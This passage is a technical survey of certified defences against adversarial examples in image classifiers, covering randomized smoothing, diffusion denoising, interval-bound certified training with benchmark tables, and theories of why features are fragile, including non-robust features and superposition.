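Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the candidate class. With σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound on that class's probability is about 0.89, so the certified radius is 0.61 instead of the 0.64 that the observed frequency of 0.9 would give.

The failure probability, α, limits the chance that unlucky noise draws produce a radius that is too large. It applies separately to each image and is not the chance that an attack succeeds. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates in a test of 500 images is at most 0.5, so the effect on measured accuracy is negligible.

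The certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, but a deployed system votes over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Even within the certified radius, an attacker may be able to push the vote close enough to a tie that the system abstains. With σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of unperturbed ImageNet images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Certifying a large radius therefore requires more noise, and the base classifier has to classify the noisier inputs correctly.

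### Making the base classifier stable

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy ones, which leaves p_A too low for a useful certificate. The simplest remedy is to add the same kind of noise to the training images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certified accuracy dropped sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without this step.

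*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li et al., 2019) combines noise with adversarial training. The attack targets the smoothed classifier, so it looks for one perturbation that fools the network across noisy copies of an input rather than on a single copy. The base network then trains on the perturbed inputs. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at a radius of 3.

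Another approach is to remove the noise before classification. The certificate still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with an existing diffusion model and an existing image classifier, without retraining either. A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from mixtures of the form √a·x + √(1−a)·noise, where a is smaller at later, noisier stages. The method works as follows:

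1. Find the stage at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², so that the noise levels match.
2. Multiply the noisy image by √a.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

A single denoising step takes much less compute than the hundreds that a diffusion model normally uses to generate an image. With the standard procedure, it also gives the classifier a better image, because the result is blurry but mostly faithful, whereas repeated steps add fresh noise and introduce false details. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra denoising steps add variance. A procedure that adds no fresh noise can do better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

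Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoiser's output equals the clean image plus σ times the error in its noise estimate. They fine-tune the classifier on the worst of these errors, which they find by changing the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

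The table gives certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets. Hedayatnia and colleagues report the last two rows.

| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation, 2019 | 500 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
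| Diffusion denoising with a fine-tuned classifier | 100 | 68% (76%) | 59% (76%) | 49% (76%) | 39% (67%) | 22% (67%) |
| Fine-tuning on the worst denoising errors, 2025 | 100 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 56% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |

Part of the jump in 2022 came from a much stronger classifier, which had 305 million parameters and was trained on images beyond the ImageNet training set. At a radius of 3, the method did worse than an ensemble from 2021, which certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model generates content from another class when the noise is very strong.

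The 2025 figures are the highest in the table, but they come from a test of 100 images, which has a margin of error of up to ten points either way. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already certified 53.0% at a radius of 1.5 by adding a second round of smoothing after the denoising, and the 2025 test is too small to establish that 56% is an improvement.

### Choosing the noise level

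The rows of the table combine results from classifiers with different noise levels, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. Carlini and colleagues give separate results for each level:

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

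The zeros come from the sampling limit of 3.2σ. A defender who wants any certificates at a radius of 2 has to use σ = 1, which lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 21 points compared with σ = 0.25.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this problem by choosing σ separately for each image. A perturbation might change the chosen σ, and with it the classifier that the certificate describes, but the paper proves that the certificate still holds within any distance over which σ stays the same. A second smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and its own certificate provides that distance. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together.

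The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. A defender who only wants to measure a system's robustness can certify a test set once. The time required is a serious obstacle when each decision needs its own certificate immediately, as it might in a robot or a vehicle.

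*RRISE* (2026) reviews ways to sample less, such as stopping once the radius is stable or using fewer noisy copies for easy images. These methods reduce the average amount of computation, but the network must still classify noisy copies of every input. Lin and colleagues avoid this by treating the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise. This lets them estimate how the class probabilities vary and sample from that estimate instead of running the network again. On small devices, their method was up to 494 times faster.

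Lin and colleagues argue theoretically that their certificates are valid, but their confidence bound only accounts for chance in sampling from a linear approximation, which assumes that the noise is small. Useful noise levels are not small in high dimensions, so these certificates seem less reliable than those from direct sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the sampling for each input with a proxy that takes less computation, but the resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs and not for each one.

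### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing is poorly suited to ℓ∞ budgets. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if p_A and p_B are all we know about the base classifier, the perturbations it provably withstands form exactly an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all d values by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. The certificate therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of only

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

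For ImageNet, √d is 388, so even a radius of 3 covers slightly less than 2/255. The usual budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1, about twice the largest in the table.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would work for other norms. But Blum and colleagues argued in 2020 that smoothing may be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness on high-dimensional images, whatever kind of noise is used.

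High resolution does help in one way, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and a classifier can therefore average out more noise. Making an image four times as wide and four times as tall should allow a σ about four times as large. The ℓ2 radius then grows by the same factor as √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays about the same. On this argument, higher resolution needn't make the problem worse, but it doesn't solve it.

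### Probabilistic and deterministic certificates

Lipschitz networks also certify ℓ2 radii, so they can be compared directly with randomized smoothing. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the noise-augmented smoothed classifier from 2019 certified 37% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, the strongest Lipschitz network on that test. Neither used extra training data, and LipNeXt has two billion parameters while the smoothed classifier used a standard ResNet-50. The 2019 figure comes from only 500 images, but a gap of almost 15 points is too large to be chance. Diffusion denoising widens the gap to 32 points, although some of that comes from extra data.

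On CIFAR-10, smoothed classifiers and Lipschitz networks are usually tested at slightly different radii. Diffusion denoising with a fine-tuned classifier and no outside images certified 63.8% at a radius of 0.5. The best LipNeXt network, trained with generated images, certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424. The gap narrows at smaller radii, where the smoothed classifier certified 76.7% at 0.25 and LipNeXt certified 81.7% at 0.141 and 68.6% at 0.282. LipNeXt's clean accuracy was higher, at 92.7% against 85.9%. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, put the largest practical radii at about 3 for smoothing and 0.5 for Lipschitz networks. The 0.5 figure is now too low, given LipNeXt's results at a radius of 1.

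Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering this chance would take many more noisy copies of the input. The second point seems overstated. When every copy gets the same class, reducing the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% requires only twice as many copies for the same radius. Sampling can never reduce the chance to zero, but the number of copies needed even at 0.1% is a much bigger practical disadvantage. Lipschitz networks don't need noisy copies, and their certificates apply to the network that makes the prediction.

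## Interval bounds and networks trained to be verified

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing are strongest against ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞ budgets, certificates usually come from bounding the network's outputs over the whole box of permitted images. If the bounds guarantee that the correct class's logit is always the largest, no attack within the budget can succeed.

A network can be robust and still have outputs that are very hard to bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network against perturbations of up to 2/255. It kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. A network trained for 8/255 kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified none of the 500.

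### Complete and incomplete verification

A verifier looks for the smallest lead that the correct class has over any other class, anywhere in the box. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that this lead is positive or returns an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the lead. This is much faster, but a negative bound does not show whether the box contains an adversarial example.

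Exact verification is hard because some ReLUs can be on or off depending on the perturbation. If every unit's state were fixed, the network would be linear and the smallest lead would be easy to find. With n of these unstable units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, or about a billion for n = 30.

No known shortcut for exact verification always works, because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one is. A network can therefore encode a logical formula, and checking whether any input pushes its output over a threshold means checking whether the formula can be true. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

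Modern complete verifiers use a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute quick bounds on the correct class's lead, and stop if they prove that it is positive.
2. Run an attack, and stop if it finds an adversarial example.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit and treat its two states as separate cases. The bounds in each case are tighter, because that unit is now linear.
4. Repeat for each unsettled case until none remain or time runs out.

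### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the fastest way to get such bounds. It gives each unit a range of possible values, described by a centre μ and a radius r. For the input, μ is the image and every entry of r is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU turns a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Repeating these two rules through the network gives a range for every logit.

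The ranges always contain the true outputs, but they can be much too wide because IBP treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose two hidden units both copy a positive input x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. But if x can vary by r in either direction, IBP gives the interval [−2r, 2r], because it allows one copy to be at its highest value while the other is at its lowest.

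The excess can build up quickly over many layers. For example, a linear layer that replaces a pair of values (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) returns the original pair when applied twice, but each application multiplies the interval radius by √2. After twenty applications, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. A Lipschitz bound in ℓ2 avoids this excess because the layer is orthogonal.

### Tighter bounds from linear relaxations

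Verifiers can get tighter bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the input. In the copying example, such a method records that both units equal x, so the subtraction correctly gives 0.

Unstable ReLUs need an approximation. Wong and Kolter's convex outer polytope, from 2018, encloses the graph of each one in a triangle. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output a must satisfy

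$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

For a range from −1 to 1, the triangle allows outputs between 0 and 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0, while an interval would allow outputs from 0 to 1. The triangles and the linear layers define a flat-sided region, the polytope, that contains every output the network can produce. CROWN, a related method, uses one line above each ReLU and one below, and follows these lines back to the input.

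According to *Position* (2025), linear relaxations usually give tighter bounds, while IBP works with more kinds of network. For a long time, both methods could handle only a limited range of architectures.

### Training on the bounds

Instead of looking for better bounds on a given network, certified training looks for a network that is easy to bound. Let m_i be the proven lower bound on the correct class's lead over class i. The training loss is then

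$$L_{\text{cert}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace this loss to Wong and Kolter. The loss is an upper bound on the true worst loss in the box, whereas adversarial training uses a lower bound. If L_cert is below log 2, every m_i is positive and the prediction is certified.

Training on interval bounds discourages the network from relying on quantities that cancel, because cancellation does not narrow the interval. Suppose the two copies of x have output weights a and b. The true output has a radius of |a + b|r, while the interval has a radius of (|a| + |b|)r, which is larger when a and b have opposite signs. The loss also favours units that stay off throughout the box, because these add nothing to the radius. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a common benchmark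 for certified training, found that networks trained this way also have fewer unstable units. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many as a strong form of adversarial training did. Having fewer unstable units also makes branch and bound easier.

Networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) can represent fewer functions, which lowers their clean accuracy. Training is also unstable at first, when the intervals are very wide. Gowal and colleagues, who made IBP training practical in 2018, therefore started with ε at zero and raised it gradually over hundreds of epochs. In 2021, Shi, Wang and colleagues shortened this schedule by using smaller initial weights and an extra penalty that stabilises the early epochs.

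CROWN-IBP combines interval bounds for the hidden layers with linear relaxations for the final output, then usually moves to pure intervals as ε grows.

### Why looser bounds can train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared five ways of computing bounds on four image datasets. Tighter relaxations generally gave worse results, and none of them consistently beat IBP. This is surprising because tighter bounds restrict the weights less, which should produce better networks.

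The accepted explanation is that tight bounds make the loss hard to minimise. CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU, for example, normally has a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller gap. If the unit's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lowest possible output is 0. If the range is −1 to 1.01, the slope is 1 and the lowest output drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump in a way the gradient does not reflect, which does not happen with interval bounds. Some tight relaxations also make the loss very sensitive to the weights, which probably creates more poor local minima where training can get stuck.

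If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should improve training with tight relaxations. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, and finds that tight relaxations then produce better networks in many settings. Mao and colleagues still consider interval bounds the most effective choice overall.

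The paradox also depends on the perturbation budget. When Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned CROWN-IBP and IBP on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94% of test images at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP, but at 8/255 IBP was about one point ahead. The best CROWN-IBP settings at 2/255 kept more of the tighter bounds until the end of training, while those at 8/255 dropped them almost entirely.

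### Mixing attacks with bounds

Adversarial training gives accurate networks that are hard to verify, and IBP training does the reverse, so most recent methods combine them.

SABR runs PGD to find a damaging point in the permitted box, then computes interval bounds over a much smaller box around that point. In the copying example, shrinking the radius to a tenth also shrinks the false range to a tenth. MTL-IBP simply mixes the two losses:

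$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

*TAPS* (2023) splits the network, using interval bounds for the first part and PGD for the second. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst loss. A verifier computes the certificates after training, so this does not weaken them.

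The best mix depends heavily on ε. In De Palma's experiments, MTL-IBP gave the interval loss a weight of 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The radius of SABR's small box was 1% of the full radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. Networks trained for the smaller budget therefore stay fairly hard to bound and rely on a powerful verifier. For one published MTL-IBP network, an incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of images at 2/255, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, branch and bound added less than one percentage point.

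Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a student network to reproduce the teacher's internal features as well as to have good bounds. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD part of MTL-IBP with a term that matches the student's class probabilities under attack to the teacher's on the clean image. This gives the student a finite target for the gap between logits. If the teacher assigns two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal gap is log 9, or about 2.2, whereas ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger gap. The teachers can improve the students' certified accuracy even though the teachers themselves are almost impossible to certify.

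### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for networks trained separately for each budget. All except SortNet use the same seven-layer ReLU design.

| Method | Reported by | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
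| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | De Palma | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, mixing attacks with bounds added about eight points of certified accuracy and more than ten of clean accuracy over IBP. The newest methods differ by much less. AD-CERT is 0.48 points ahead of CC-Dist, and Kaulen and colleagues found that repeated training runs of one method can vary by about that much.

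Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same teacher and software. AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43% over six runs, so most of that gap probably comes from the choice of teacher and settings.

### The effect of tuning

Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report results for a single choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues instead used 300 training runs per method and budget to search for the best trade-offs that four methods could achieve. The next table compares some of their results with the common benchmark's. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

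| Method | Benchmark, 2/255 | Retuned, 2/255 | Benchmark, 8/255 | Retuned, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

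Retuning helped CROWN-IBP most, so some of the apparent progress since 2020 came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned old ones. Tuning can also matter more than a new loss. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 1/255, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT.

These figures are probably all too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they used held-out training images instead, the trade-offs were worse in almost every case. The networks may then have had fewer images to train on, which could explain part of the drop.

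### Limits at the larger budget

At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved. The newest ReLU network in the first table certifies only 0.56 points more than plain IBP, although its clean accuracy is about five points higher. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six of them on 10,000 handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and 452 of the digits were certified by none of the six methods. If the failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such digits.

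SortNet reaches a higher certified accuracy at this budget, 40.39%. Its layers are built from sorting operations, and its certificates follow from its Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ∞. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit here. Even SortNet is far below the 75.28% accuracy of the best adversarially trained network under AutoAttack, though that network is much larger and AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

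Methods designed for ℓ2 are surprisingly competitive at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The ℓ∞ box lies within an ℓ2 distance of 0.435 from the image, so the 63.8% of images that the diffusion-denoised classifier certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 are also certified at this ℓ∞ radius. That is almost as many as AD-CERT certifies, but it takes much more computation. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is four times as large.

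## Why some features are fragile

The defences described so far limit how much a network's output changes when an image changes slightly. Two explanations for why ordinary training produces networks that need such limits concern features, the quantities that a network computes from its input and uses in its decision. One is that networks learn some patterns in the data because they predict the label well, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. The other is that networks store more features than they can keep separate, so disturbing some features corrupts others.

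### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define these terms for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of each input:

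$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on clean inputs, but the attacker can make the correlation negative.

Suppose pixel A equals the label in 90% of images and its opposite in the rest, while pixel B always equals 0.01 times the label. A has a usefulness of 0.8. B, multiplied by 100 to give it a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 lowers A's usefulness to 0.7, but lowers B's to 1 − 10 = −9. Ordinary training favours B because it rewards only accuracy on clean images.

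*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out a flaw in the definition. Suppose pixel C is 0.01 or −0.01 at random, with no relation to the label. Adding C, scaled up like B, to A and rescaling the sum gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.57, which an attacker can lower to −6.6. This feature counts as useful and non-robust, although its useful part, A, is robust and its fragile part, C, is noise. The case for non-robust features therefore rests more on experiments than on the definition.

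### Training on a robustified dataset

If fragile features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing those features should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that they had adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They rebuilt every training image as follows:

1. Take an image x, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
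2. Change the starting image by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same outputs for it as for x.
3. Save the result with x's label.

The rebuilt image has the features the robust network uses. Its other patterns come mostly from the random starting image, so they shouldn't help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on real images. As a control, they rebuilt the images to match an ordinary network's last hidden layer.

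| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images gave the new network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. Their network kept 18.93% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was as low as 12.37%, and they conclude that the robustified dataset isn't really robust. But the ℓ∞ budget is a harder test than the original, because it permits ℓ2 lengths of up to 0.87,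 and the effect seems to be real but modest.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class for it, and used PGD to find a perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that class. They labelled the perturbed image with the new class, which looks wrong to a person because the image has barely changed. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine larger ones.

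| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with unperturbed images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| A random class for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative, although its figures are lower. In that version of CIFAR-10, every image labelled "deer" shows a cat with a perturbation towards deer. A network that learned what the pictures show would classify real cats as deer. The new network classified 43.7% of test images correctly and put only 16.2% in the class after the correct one in the list. It had learned mainly from the perturbations, even though the visible patterns also predicted the training labels.

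When Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network assigned 5.8% of test images to the correct class and 65.5% to the next class. Such small perturbations can't easily make a robust network predict the target class, so they probably carried little information about that class.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture did on the real test set, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is the expected result if transfer depends on both networks learning the same fragile features.

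### Objections to the relabelling experiment

A perturbation can slightly shift robust features as well as fragile ones. When labels are random, visible patterns cancel out on average, so even a small shift may be enough to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a classifier on ten provably robust linear features. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the randomly relabelled images, well above the 10% expected by chance, but 6.81% when trained on images relabelled with the next class in the list. Robust features could therefore explain a good part of the 63.3% result, but they don't seem to explain the 43.7% result.

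Some adversarial examples exploit errors peculiar to one network, as Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten others on the correct class. With ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2.5, it fooled its target 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then trained a new network on examples labelled with the class after the correct one. It reached 2.8% accuracy on the real test set, compared with 33.2% when trained on PGD examples.

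Fragility can arise even when the data have no fragile features. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. After the network had fitted almost all 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its classification of nearly every test image. The network had been robust after one epoch, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

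Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept both results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They say their original claim was that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing errors such as overfitting won't remove adversarial examples altogether. They never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from such features or that the dataset is solely to blame. The experiments support this narrower claim well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) extends the distinction with a measure, based on a group of networks, for identifying which adversarial examples use non-robust features.

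Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the perturbations matter. Wallace trained a CIFAR-10 network for two epochs, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace argues that a new network can learn some of what a trained network knows from its wrong labels, and that the relabelling experiment with perturbed images is a special case of this. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network must be learning useful features, which is their own hypothesis. They also note that Nakkiran's examples were labelled in the same way, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing. This comparison is a good answer to Wallace because it shows that the type of perturbation matters, not just the source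 of the labels.

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help ordinary classifiers, but doubt that they are useful more generally. They rebuilt images from an ordinary network's features and trained networks on them by four methods, one that uses labels and three that don't. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a ratio to the result from training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images rebuilt from a robust network. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may be right, but a shortcut that predicts labels on new images still meets the definition of a useful feature.

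### How superposition makes features interfere

Non-robust features explain what an attacker can exploit in the data, but not how a network represents it. The rival account starts with that representation. It assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If an image contains an amount aᵢ of feature i, and vᵢ is that feature's direction, with length 1, the layer's output is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. A later layer reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

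$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with n units has room for only n such directions. Storing more than n features is called superposition.

Three features in a plane can have directions 120° apart, which makes vᵢ·vⱼ = −1/2 for each pair. If an image contains an amount 1 of one feature and none of the others, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is exactly right. Superposition therefore causes little error when features rarely occur together, and it lets a network represent more features.

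An attacker can make them occur together. Suppose one of the features is fur, the image contains 0.8 of it, and the network predicts "animal" if the reading is above 0.5. The attacker can change the amount of each feature by 0.2. If the directions were at right angles, the attacker could only lower the fur reading to 0.6, and the prediction would stand. In the plane, the attacker can also raise each of the other two features from 0 to 0.2, which lowers the fur reading by another 0.1 each:

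$$0.8 - 0.2 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

The prediction changes even though fur is still present in the image at 0.6. The effect grows with the number of features. If 100 directions share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, the typical overlap is about 0.2. Changing all 100 features by the same small amount can then move the reading for one feature about 21 times as far as changing that feature alone would.

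### Tests in small models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the training data increased superposition and generally made the reconstructions easier to disrupt, although vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a comparison of two networks, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the non-robust one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

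In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a classification task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network had to pass its inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. Perturbations found with PGD closely matched those predicted from the geometry of the class directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

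The zero is not very surprising. An attack counted only if it left the correct class unchanged, so a network that always gives the right answer has no adversarial examples by definition, and a linear network with enough dimensions can solve this task exactly. The experiment still shows that superposition can cause vulnerability by itself, which is all that Stevinson and colleagues claim.

They also found that attacks transfer more often between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. When input features were independent, each network settled on a different arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between features forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

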